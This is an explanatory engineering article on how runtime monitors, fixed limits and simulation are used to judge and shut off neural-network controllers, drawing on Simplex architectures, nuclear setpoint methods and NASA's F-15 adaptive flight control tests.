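# Fixed Limits and Simulation as Safety Criteria for Learned Controllers

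## What a safety criterion for a learned controller has to decide

A learned controller is a program trained to issue commands to a physical system. Most are neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among their uses. A safety criterion is the rule engineers use to decide whether a controller may operate the system and when to take control away from it. It can be a fixed limit, such as a maximum steering rate, that shuts the controller off when breached. Or it can rest on simulation, where engineers judge a computer model's prediction of how the controller's commands will affect the physical system.

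### The control loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a power grid. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its condition at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs twelve numbers for its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation. Sensors measure the state, the controller turns the measurement into a command such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the plant moves, and the sensors measure again. Each command changes the state that the controller uses to compute the next one, so a small error can grow with each cycle.

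When engineers do not fully trust the controller, they add a runtime monitor and a fallback to this loop. The monitor checks the state, the proposed command or both against the criterion in every cycle. The fallback is a simpler controller or a stopping procedure that engineers do trust. If the criterion is breached, the monitor trips, meaning that it disconnects the learned controller and connects the fallback.

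Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes capability from authority: the learned controller supplies the capable behaviour, but its commands reach the plant only while the monitor's check holds. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a related design, the safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of cutting the controller off.

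The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which an F-16 student lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a monitor doesn't depend on how the pilot or controller it overrides works internally, so the same design suits a neural network.

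A criterion also has to specify when the learned controller regains control of the plant. In an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the breach clears. Near the boundary, control can then switch back and forth many times, which wears out actuators and makes the ride rough. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. For example, Auto GCAS keeps flying its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and other systems wait for a human to reset them.

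### Why engineers judge outputs and consequences

It would be better to prove in advance that the learned controller never leads the plant into harm. Testing alone cannot show this. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme runs for nearly that long. Reading the network does not help much either, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, and no line of code specifies what it will do in a crosswind.

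Safety can be proved mathematically for small cases. The usual method starts from a box of initial states and computes a region certain to contain every state the plant could reach one step later. The verifier repeats this up to a time horizon, then checks whether any region contains an unsafe state. To keep that certainty, each region has to be somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates. After enough steps, the region may overlap unsafe states that no real trajectory would enter, which makes the result inconclusive even if the controller is safe. Exact methods avoid the excess but, as Li and colleagues point out, typically scale poorly. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) reports that deciding whether a loop containing a single-neuron network will settle at its resting point is NP-hard in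 general, which means no known method stays fast on every instance as the problem grows.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification tools on twelve standard test problems. The paper's own new tool solved ten, and the best of the five older tools solved eight. None of the six certified a quadrotor over fifty steps, or five seconds of flight, although its controller had only three hidden layers of 64 units each. None certified a docking spacecraft with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 256 units. Networks that steer robots from camera images are far larger than either controller. A proof also applies only to the equations that model the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from them.

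Engineers mostly judge a learned controller by the signals around its network or by the effects of its commands, without inspecting the network itself. The safety check therefore does not become harder as the network grows, and nobody has to redo it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend runtime assurance as a way to raise confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not as a substitute for that confidence.

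### Two kinds of criterion, each with two uses

To apply a fixed limit, the monitor, or an engineer with a test log, compares the present value of a signal with a set value. The signal may be a command, a speed, a temperature or a number computed from the network's own activity. A simulation predicts what happens next by running the controller and plant forward in a model from a given state. Each such run is called a rollout.

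Either kind can serve to approve a controller before deployment or to shut it down during operation.

| | Approval before deployment | Shutdown during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Engineers run trials and reject the controller if a signal passes its limit | The monitor compares the signal with its limit in every cycle and trips on a breach |
| Simulation | Engineers run many rollouts from varied starting states and reject the controller if too many end in harm | The monitor runs a short rollout from the present state and trips if it ends badly |

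The columns differ more than the table suggests. To approve a controller, engineers judge it over all the situations they thought to include, and they can take weeks. A monitor deciding whether to trip has to judge a single situation within a control cycle, usually with no human to consult. A number that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other. A controller that fails in one rollout out of a thousand might be acceptable if a monitor catches that case in time, but the monitor can't use the failure rate to determine whether the current situation is that case.

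### Allowed states and recoverable states

Safety rules usually forbid certain states. For example, an aircraft must stay above the ground, and a wingman must keep at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. All other states are allowed (the literature also calls them admissible). The most obvious criterion applies the rule directly and trips when the plant is about to break it.

A monitor that waits until a rule is broken generally acts too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not broken any rule yet, but no brake can stop it in time. In a slower example from Wabersich and colleagues, the steering angle fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but may no longer be able to avoid leaving it. The monitor has to act between the bad command and the harm, while the harm can still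 be avoided.

The criterion should therefore protect a smaller set of states, the recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the term in nearly these words, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) adds that the set has to allow for the plant's inertia, so that the fallback has time to act. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback, so fitting better brakes to the same car facing the same wall makes more states recoverable. Because the fallback has to keep the plant safe indefinitely, a look-ahead that stops too early can pass an unrecoverable state.

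The gap between the two sets can be wide. Wabersich and colleagues use the exercise of balancing an upright pendulum, one metre long with a mass of two kilograms, using a motor that can exert at most 3 newton metres. The rules allow the pendulum to lean up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. At that lean, gravity exerts almost 6 newton metres, about twice the motor's maximum. It follows from their figures that the motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 9 degrees. If the pendulum is at rest between 9 and 17 degrees, it is within the rules, but the motor cannot stop it from falling. The rules also allow a swing of 0.6 radians per second. At that speed, the motor cannot stop even an exactly upright pendulum before it leans too far to recover, although its angle is at the centre of the allowed range.

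Both kinds of criterion can be seen as attempts to locate the same boundary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish region-based checks, for which engineers work out a set of trusted states beforehand, from trajectory-based checks, for which the monitor computes at run time where the fallback would take the plant from its current state. A fixed limit that engineers set from experience is a rough version of the region-based check. It uses one or a few numbers to approximate a boundary in a state space that may have twelve dimensions. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that when the region is calculated carefully, conservative errors accumulate, so the calculated region is smaller than the true one and the monitor switches to the fallback more often than it needs to.

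### The four outcomes, and lateness

Either the learned controller, left alone, would have caused harm, or it would not. Either the monitor trips or it stays silent.

| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor trips | Correct trip | False alarm |
| Monitor stays silent | False reassurance | Correct silence |

Hobbs and colleagues present the same table in terms of statistical tests, where a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed detection is a Type II error. They also point out that the tolerable rate of each error depends on the system. Lift doors should almost never fail to detect a person, but they can sometimes reopen unnecessarily because people can take the stairs. On a fighter jet, however, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission.

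False reassurance tends to be easier to notice than a false alarm, because something breaks. Once the fallback has taken over, nobody sees what the learned controller would have done, so a false alarm and a correct trip may look exactly alike in the operating log. To tell them apart, somebody has to restore the system to its state at the moment of the trip and let the learned controller continue, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

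The table also leaves out timing. A monitor may correctly predict harm but trip only after the last recoverable state. The plant is then no better off than if the monitor had not tripped, so such a trip belongs with false reassurance, even though it counts as a detected failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the usual way of scoring robot monitors, by how well they separate failed runs from successful ones. In its example, a robot drops a block into an awkward spot. If the robot carries on, it fails repeatedly, but it can still finish the job after a reset. Whether an alarm at that moment is too late therefore depends on what the robot can do in response.

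Some evaluations give credit for early alarms. *ReAP* (2026), on a monitor for robot failures, divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the run and scores a missed failure as one, the same as the latest possible alarm. This convention is sensible, but an alarm halfway through a run scores 0.5 whether or not a rescue was still possible.

The monitor itself is one of several sources of delay, so a more thorough check is not necessarily safer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, notes that the computing time a monitor spends diagnosing a problem may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

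### What a shutdown can and cannot do

A trip only changes which program commands the plant. Whether this makes the plant safer depends on the fallback and on the plant's state when the fallback takes over. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the fallback is guaranteed to satisfy the safety specification if the plant starts in the recoverable region. They add that engineers who assume the fallback is correct without verifying it lose every guarantee the architecture was supposed to give. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* also requires that the fallback and the switching component run without error.

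There are two approaches to meeting these conditions. One verifies the fallback before deployment, and so keeps it simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) developed the other in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. It accepts an unverified fallback and does the checking at run time. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system keeps the most recent safe trajectory it has computed and can revert to it at any time.

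A second copy of the learned controller is not a suitable fallback. Copies tend to share their faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, so a situation that makes one fail is likely to make the other fail too. The fallback also does not have to complete the controller's task. On the F-16, Auto GCAS performs only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull at five times the force of gravity, and then the pilot resumes control.

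For ground vehicles, the obvious fallback is to stop, which Hobbs and colleagues accept provided the vehicle comes to rest in a safe location. A car that halts in a lane of fast traffic creates a new danger, and *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) lists sudden stops among the problems robotaxi passengers face. Other plants cannot stop at all. A fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

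The designers of Auto GCAS took seriously the possibility that the rescue itself could do damage. In the requirements, they ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It must also not intervene when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since with a faulty navigation unit it could roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground.

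## Choosing a signal and setting its limit

For a fixed limit, the signal matters more than the value, because no value will catch a failure that leaves the signal unchanged. The signal also affects how engineers can set the value. For example, they can set a pressure limit below the pressure at which a vessel bursts, but there is no level of uncertainty in a neural network at which anything breaks.

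### Limits on the command

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested a modified F-15 in which three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to a conventional flight controller. The networks kept learning in flight so the aircraft could adapt to damage, such as a jammed stabilator (one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll). Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues designed a monitor for this aircraft that could return control to its conventional control laws (*Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, 2004).

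Their simplest check is a range check, which caps the size of the networks' output and so catches extreme values. A command can also be dangerous because it changes too fast, so they added a floating limiter, which places a window around the signal's present value. The command can change at any speed inside the window. The window follows the command, but only up to a set speed, so a command that keeps changing quickly in one direction reaches the edge and the limiter holds it there. The range check is still necessary because the window keeps up with a command that grows slowly, so the floating limiter alone would let that command grow indefinitely.

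A single breach may be only noise, so the monitor trips only if the signal stays at its limit for a set number of consecutive steps, three in the team's example. The count returns to zero if the signal moves back. The limiter cuts the command to the permitted value from the first step, so the plant does not receive the excess during the count. In a simulated test in which a stabilator jammed and later came free, the monitor flagged breaches an eighth of a second after they began.

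None of these checks take into account the situation in which the controller issues the command. A five-degree steering command is neither large nor sudden, but it can take the car off the road on a bend that needs a different angle.

### Limits on the plant's response

Limits on the plant's state are more directly related to the harm they are meant to prevent. The F-15 monitor had bounds on speed, altitude, accelerations, rates of rotation, and the angles at which the air meets the aircraft. Such limits detect problems from any cause, including a broken part, but often late.

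In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that warns test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre before the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. A warning counts only if it comes a quarter of a second ahead. In simulated flights, they compared a limit on the present acceleration with a limit on the acceleration predicted for a quarter of a second later by a linear formula from the last three readings. For the same permitted rate of missed warnings, the limit on predicted acceleration caused fewer false alarms.

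Engineers can also limit the tracking error, which is the difference between the motion the controller called for and the motion the plant made. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) does this for a wheeled robot with a neural-network controller, using a limit that narrows with time:

limit(t) = (a − b) · e^(−kt) + b

Here a is the error the engineers tolerate at the start of a movement, b is the error they tolerate once the robot has settled, and k sets how fast the limit narrows. If a is 0.5 metres per second, b is 0.1 and k is 1 per second, the limit after two seconds is about 0.15. When the error exceeds the limit, the safety layer withholds the command and the robot halts. A constant limit would have to be loose enough for the start of every movement, so it would miss a moderate error that never goes away.

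### Signals from inside the network

If a network keeps learning in operation, engineers can also monitor its weights, the numbers that learning adjusts. Napolitano and colleagues tried limits on the sum of the weights and on the sum of their updates. In one simulated failure of a control surface, the limit on the network's output detected the problem but the limit on the sum of the weights did not. The reverse happened in another failure.

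The team started with 36 candidate signals and found none redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a fault. They kept only six, the tracking error and the network output on each of the three axes, because they needed a monitor simpler to validate. More signals could have shortened detection times. The team noted that tighter limits on the six could do the same but would cause more false alarms.

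A network's weights stay constant once it stops learning, so there is no change in them to limit. For robot controllers of this kind, researchers often monitor uncertainty instead. Many of these controllers produce a short plan of future actions by random sampling, and the samples can be compared. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) measures how much successive plans disagree and adds up the disagreement over the run.

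The variance of the sampled actions can be a misleading measure of disagreement because it can be high even when every plan is good. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with half the sampled plans going each way. They measure entropy instead, which stays low when the samples form a few tight clusters and rises when they scatter.

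Römer and colleagues' monitor also checks whether the camera images are unfamiliar. It uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to reproduce the first network's output on images from successful runs. Their outputs agree only when the images are familiar. The monitor adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their limits, because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes and successful runs include moments of uncertainty.

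Disagreement does not reveal a network that is consistently wrong, and a signal computed only from the commands cannot show that the plant is failing to follow them. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the example of cable-driven surgical instruments, which do not always move as commanded. They trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show a few steps after a given series of commands, and they set a limit on how far the real image may differ from the prediction.

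Using the camera at the instrument's wrist, their monitor detected 95.6 percent of failures on four surgical tasks and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. Averaged over four separate trainings of the model, the detection rate was 93.4 percent and the false alarm rate was 4.7 percent. The researchers had deliberately induced 230 of the 320 failures, so the detection rate depends partly on which failures they thought to induce.

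### Observed range plus a margin

The oldest way to set a limit is to record the signal during normal operation and add a margin to the highest values. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how NASA's F-15 team did this for the learning dead zones of the neural networks. A dead zone is an error limit below which a network does not change its weights. Without one, the networks would have adapted constantly to trivial errors. The team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, recorded the errors and set the dead zones at 120 percent of them. The team also capped the size of each weight to restrict the networks' authority in early flights.

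A breach of a dead zone starts learning instead of a shutdown, but choosing its limit involves the same trade-off. In flight tests, the team locked one stabilator and asked two pilots to fly in formation with another aircraft. With learning on, one pilot found that the aircraft tended to rock from side to side in response to his corrections. In two of three tests, he rated its roll control 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With the same stabilator locked but learning off, he had rated the aircraft 3 or 4.

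Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to a weight in the pitch network that fed roll motion into pitch. According to their linear model of the aircraft, a larger weight in the roll network would have cured the rocking. That weight never grew, because the dead zone removed every roll error the task produced. Formation flying consists mainly of pitch corrections, and even during the rocking the roll errors stayed below the limit set from the simulated manoeuvres. One pitch weight also reached its cap, and a higher cap might have allowed better pitch control. They concluded that the dead zones needed to be smaller, but not so small that the system became too sensitive.

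Aircraft engineers still set many limits by hand. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, a May 2026 conference paper by Antonakis and Kraïem, describes how industry protects the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft may fly. Engineers analyse test data to find boundaries for quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed and bank angle, then tune the functions that keep the aircraft inside them. Antonakis and Kraïem call the process laborious, expensive and slow, especially for unconventional designs. They have a reason to stress its faults because they are proposing a replacement, but their description matches what the F-15 team did.

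Their replacement also uses a margin, but applies it to the uncertainty of a neural network they train to predict the aircraft's motion. They limit this uncertainty to ten times the level found in the training data. The factor of ten is the only number to tune, and its value made little difference in their simulations because the uncertainty rises steeply as soon as the aircraft leaves the conditions covered by the data. The choice of margin matters far more for a signal that rises gradually.

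### Calibration to a chosen false-alarm rate

A 20 percent margin doesn't tell anyone how often good runs will breach the limit. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the signal's distribution, does. Several research groups working on robot monitors adopted it in 2025 and 2026. The engineers decide what share of successful runs may end in a false alarm, collect a set of successful runs and note the peak value of the signal in each. Huang and colleagues use the standard rule. With N runs and a target rate α, the limit is the peak whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

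k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a target of 5 percent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the limit is the 95th smallest peak. Four of the 99 runs went above it.

The proof is by counting. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

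Using peaks makes the 5 percent apply to a whole run. If engineers set the limit so that 5 percent of individual readings exceeded it, a run of 200 independent readings would almost certainly set off an alarm.

Under this rule, a 5 percent target requires at least 19 successful runs. With exactly 19, the limit is the highest peak, and with fewer, even the highest peak is too low to guarantee 5 percent. A target of one false alarm in a thousand runs requires at least 999 successful runs. The rate is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected, so with a 5 percent target, a limit from one particular set of 99 can easily have a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 7 percent.

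*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) presents conformal calibration as a way to avoid arbitrary tuning for each task. It leaves out the small correction for sample size and so treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. The correction matters when runs are few. With 20 runs and a 5 percent target, the rule above selects the 20th smallest peak. Without the correction, engineers would select the 19th, and the chance of a false alarm would be 2 in 21, or nearly 10 percent.

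The limit can vary over time. The uncertainty scores that Römer and colleagues use are often lowest at the start of a task, so a constant limit would be too loose there. They average the score at each point in time over some of the successful runs, then use the other successful runs to find how wide a band around that average must be for the chosen share of runs to stay inside it from start to finish. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also uses a limit that varies over time.

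Engineers who combine several limits have to recalculate the overall false-alarm rate. If any one of six signals can trip the monitor, and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 30 percent. If all the signals must exceed their limits together, as in the monitor of Römer and colleagues, the combined rate is no higher than any single signal's rate.

The guarantee assumes that new successful runs resemble the old ones closely enough that they could all have occurred in any order. A new camera, a worn gearbox or a retrained network can break this assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that one monitor, calibrated to pass about 90 percent of successful runs, passed only about 40 percent of those on real robots.

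Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover missed failures, because the calibration uses only successful runs. Suppose a monitor drew one random number per run instead of measuring anything about the robot. Conformal calibration would give it a valid 5 percent false-alarm rate, but it would detect only 5 percent of failures.

Feldman and colleagues instead calibrated on 50 unsafe runs, so their guarantee bounds the rate of missed warnings but not the rate of false alarms. Nobody can collect 50 real accidents to calibrate on, so they generated the runs in a simulator, where they varied the aircraft's properties. The guarantee therefore applies to a real aircraft only if that aircraft's properties fall within the simulated range and the simulated physics is right.

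### Working back from the harm

The nuclear industry starts from what the plant can withstand, which neither a margin nor calibration on successful runs takes into account. US regulations require a reactor's automatic protection to correct an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorses an industry standard for choosing the setting that triggers this protection.

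According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000), the industry first developed this standard in the mid-1970s, after plants had reported large numbers of events because their trip settings did not allow enough for drift, the gradual shift of an instrument's reading over time. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989) describes an inspection of the Oyster Creek plant, where the problem persisted. The plant's operator had chosen margins arbitrarily and had not accounted thoroughly for instrument errors, so settings could drift past their permitted values undetected.

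The method begins with the safety limit, the value the plant must never exceed. From an analysis of possible accidents, engineers derive a lower value, the analytical limit, at which protective action has to begin. The gap between the two allows for delays in the instruments and for the time the protection takes to work. Engineers then subtract the instrument's uncertainty, since the true pressure may be higher than the reading, and finally a margin. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a planned reactor, works through an example for a pressure sensor:

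| Quantity | Pounds per square inch | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 1,047.0 | Accident analysis |
| Instrument uncertainty | 31.4 | Seven sources of error combined |
| Limiting trip setpoint | 1,015.6 | 1,047.0 − 31.4 |
| Margin | 55.0 | Engineering judgement |
| Trip setpoint | 960.6 | 1,015.6 − 55.0 |
| Highest normal pressure | 892.0 | Ordinary operation |

The two largest of the seven errors are 27.5 for the sensor's surroundings and 13.75 for drift. The standard requires the estimate of each random error to cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. Babcock & Wilcox square the seven errors, add the squares and take the square root. Adding the errors directly would give 51.8, but independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once.

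The gap of 68.6 between the trip setpoint and the highest normal pressure protects against needless shutdowns. At each periodic test, technicians check that the setting is still within 15.1 of its intended value. Drift towards earlier trips also counts as a fault, because it may mean the equipment is deteriorating.

The margin of 55 is larger than the calculated uncertainty, so this method still relies heavily on judgement. But the judgement has its own line in the calculation, where a reviewer can question it.

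The NRC's guidance covers only safety-related instruments in nuclear power plants, and the industry did not devise the method for learned controllers, but the arithmetic can still be useful elsewhere. Suppose a robot arm must never move faster than 1 metre per second near people, its fallback takes a tenth of a second to act, and its motors can accelerate it by at most 2 metres per second every second. The arm could gain 0.2 metres per second during the delay, so the analytical limit is 0.8 metres per second. Subtracting 0.05 for sensor error and 0.05 as a margin leaves a trip setpoint of 0.7 metres per second. The acceleration figure should be the most the motors can produce, rather than what the controller usually commands, because the limit must still protect people when the controller behaves unusually.

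Setting a limit from a known harmful value works for signals such as speed, pressure or distance, but not for the disagreement between a network's samples, which has no such value.

### The case for fixed limits

Proponents of fixed limits first argue that checking them is fast and takes little computation, since the monitor makes one comparison per signal in each cycle. Feldman and colleagues point out that their monitor needs no forward simulation in flight, although they used one to prepare it. A simple check can also run on more dependable hardware than the network it monitors. On the F-15, the neural networks ran on a single research processor without a backup, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the redundant flight-critical processors.

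Fixed limits are also easy to inspect, because an engineer can read the number, ask where it came from and check a log against it. Napolitano and colleagues dropped 30 of their 36 signals largely to simplify validation, and Feldman and colleagues chose a miss rate as their criterion partly because a pilot can easily interpret it.

Proponents also value fixed limits because they do not require a model of the plant. For example, errors in simulated aerodynamics cannot affect a monitor that compares measured speed with a fixed limit. Huang and colleagues add that calibration on successful runs requires no assumptions about the type or timing of failures.

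These advantages hold for a limit on a speed or a command but weaken as the signal becomes more complex. Römer and colleagues must sample a batch of plans at every planning step, and Huang and colleagues evaluate a large network four times for each score. An engineer can read the limit on such a score but can't easily say what a value just above it means.

A monitor that runs without a model often still depends on one for its limit. The F-15 team took its dead zones from a simulator, and in the nuclear method, the analytical limit comes from an accident analysis. Calibrating the limit on real runs avoids this dependence, but someone must first operate the controller on the real plant without the limit's protection.

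## Testing a limit for false reassurance

Even a carefully chosen limit may not work, so engineers have to test it by making the controller fail and recording what the plant does next. NASA's F-15 team did this in a simulator and learned that the aircraft's fixed limits would not have protected it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the limits, the test that the limits failed and the monitor that the team then added.

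### The F-15's fixed limits

The neural networks on the F-15 ran on a single processor with no backup, so the team had to plan for that processor sending wrong commands. The worst fault they considered was a hardover, which drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The flight control computers checked sixteen continuous signals and five switches. If any of them left its permitted range, the computers disconnected the networks and returned to the conventional control laws. The pilot could select either of two sets of limits, of which these are the main ones:

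| Signal | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4 to 12° | −4 to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | −5 to 5° | −5 to 5° |
| Bank angle | −90 to 90° | −180 to 180° |
| Pitch rate | −45 to 45°/s | −60 to 60°/s |
| Roll rate | −75 to 75°/s | −300 to 300°/s |
| Yaw rate | −15 to 15°/s | −60 to 60°/s |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | −0.5 to 0.5 g | −1 to 1 g |
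| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

Normal acceleration acts at right angles to the wings and is 1 g in level flight, while lateral acceleration acts sideways. The wide envelope allows bank angles from −180 to 180 degrees, which covers every possible angle, so that check can never trip.

The pilot also required that a disconnection, starting from steady flight, disturb the aircraft by no more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g in normal acceleration. In level flight, that allows a peak of 3 g. The wide envelope permits 5 g, so a disconnection at that limit would have broken the pilot's requirement even if the conventional control laws had taken effect instantly.

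The team inserted a nose-up hardover in the simulator. The monitor tripped at 6 g, a little above the limit in the table, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g.

A lower limit might not have solved this. The acceleration rose by 4.5 g after the trip. If it had risen by the same amount after an earlier trip, keeping the peak under 3 g would have required a limit of −1.5 g, which an aircraft in level flight already exceeds. An earlier trip would have given the aircraft less time to build up momentum, so the real overshoot would have been smaller. Still, the calculation suggests that the team was limiting the wrong signal and could not have fixed the problem by changing the limit.

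The team also tried a hardover in roll. The monitor never tripped, because the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, but Larson and colleagues judged this response unacceptable too. The pitch trip at 6 g implies that the simulation used the wide envelope, whose lateral limit of 1 g is twice the 0.5 g that the pilot would accept. A disturbance between those two values would be unacceptable to the pilot but would not trip the monitor.

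An engineer who read only the log of trips would have taken false reassurance from both cases, counting the pitch case as a successful detection and the roll case as an uneventful run.

### The floating limiter

The team moved the check from the aircraft's response to the networks' commands, where a fault shows up before the aircraft moves. The new monitor was the floating limiter introduced earlier, which keeps a command within a window that moves only at a set drift rate. While the limiter is holding a command at the edge of the window, the network stops learning. If the command is still at the edge after a set persistence time, the computers disconnect the networks.

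For the pitch axis, Larson and colleagues give these settings, in which the network's command is a rotational acceleration:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Window size | 52°/s² |
| Drift rate before any failure | 1°/s² per second |
| Drift rate for 3 seconds after a stabilator locks at its trim position | 50°/s² per second |
| Drift rate after that | 90°/s² per second |
| Persistence time | 0.1 seconds |
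| Range limit, which trips at once | 300°/s² |

The limiter works against a hardover because it limits both the size and the duration of the command that reaches the aircraft. If a steady pitch command jumps to its extreme, the limiter passes a jump of at most about 52. During the tenth of a second before the trip, the edge of the window moves by only 0.1 if no failure has occurred, and by 9 at the fastest drift rate in the table. The aircraft therefore receives at most about 61, roughly a fifth of what the range limit alone would let through.

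The drift rate changes with how much the networks have to correct. When the pilot first engages them on a healthy aircraft, they have almost nothing to correct, so a large command is suspicious and the window can barely move. After a failure, they must issue large commands quickly. The team set separate drift rates for each axis and for each type and size of failure, and tuned them in the simulator until the disturbances and structural loads were acceptable.

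This arrangement depends on knowing which failure has occurred. In the tests, the flight computers inserted the failures themselves and could switch to the matching drift rates. With real damage, they would have to identify it first. This requirement conflicts with one advantage of the project's neural networks, which was that they needed no information about the nature or extent of a failure.

### Testing the limiter against structural loads

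The pilot's requirement concerned what a person in the cockpit feels. The team also had to protect the airframe, so they ran a model of its structural loads alongside the flight simulation. They required every load to stay within 80 percent of the design limit load, the greatest load the structure was designed to carry in service. The remaining 20 percent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the learning algorithm.

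The tests used demanding manoeuvres: full rolls, turns tightening to 4 g, and roll reversals at 3 g. The team repeated each manoeuvre many times, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. The timing matters because the same fault does different damage depending on whether the aircraft is level or already loaded in a turn.

The team also inserted hardovers in level flight, on an aircraft that already had one of two simulated failures. In one, a stabilator was locked. In the other, the canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, moved half as far as they should and in the wrong direction.

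| | Canards reversed, limiter off | Canards reversed, limiter on | Stabilator locked, limiter off | Stabilator locked, limiter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak normal acceleration | 11 g | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | 1.75 g | under 0.25 g |
| Highest load on the forward fuselage, as a share of the design limit | over 200% | well below 80% | over 150% | well below 80% |

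With the limiter on, both cases meet the pilot's requirement as well as the load criterion. But the team had tuned the limiter in the same simulator to meet the same criteria, so these results mainly confirm that the tuning worked for hardovers. They are weaker evidence about faults the team did not use in tuning.

If a simulated hardover pushed any load above 80 percent, the team did not fly that test condition, unless the scripted stick movements seemed partly responsible. In that case, they reran the simulation with stick movements recorded from a pilot and flew the condition if the loads stayed within 80 percent. This exception is reasonable if no pilot would move the stick as the script did, but the approval then covers only flying that resembles the recording.

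In a few cases, the limiter tripped too readily and disconnected the networks almost as soon as they engaged or in the middle of a manoeuvre. This happened with the largest failures, usually because the pitch command moved faster than the limiter allowed. Recorded pilot inputs solved this problem too, because the human pilot compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability, which the script did not.

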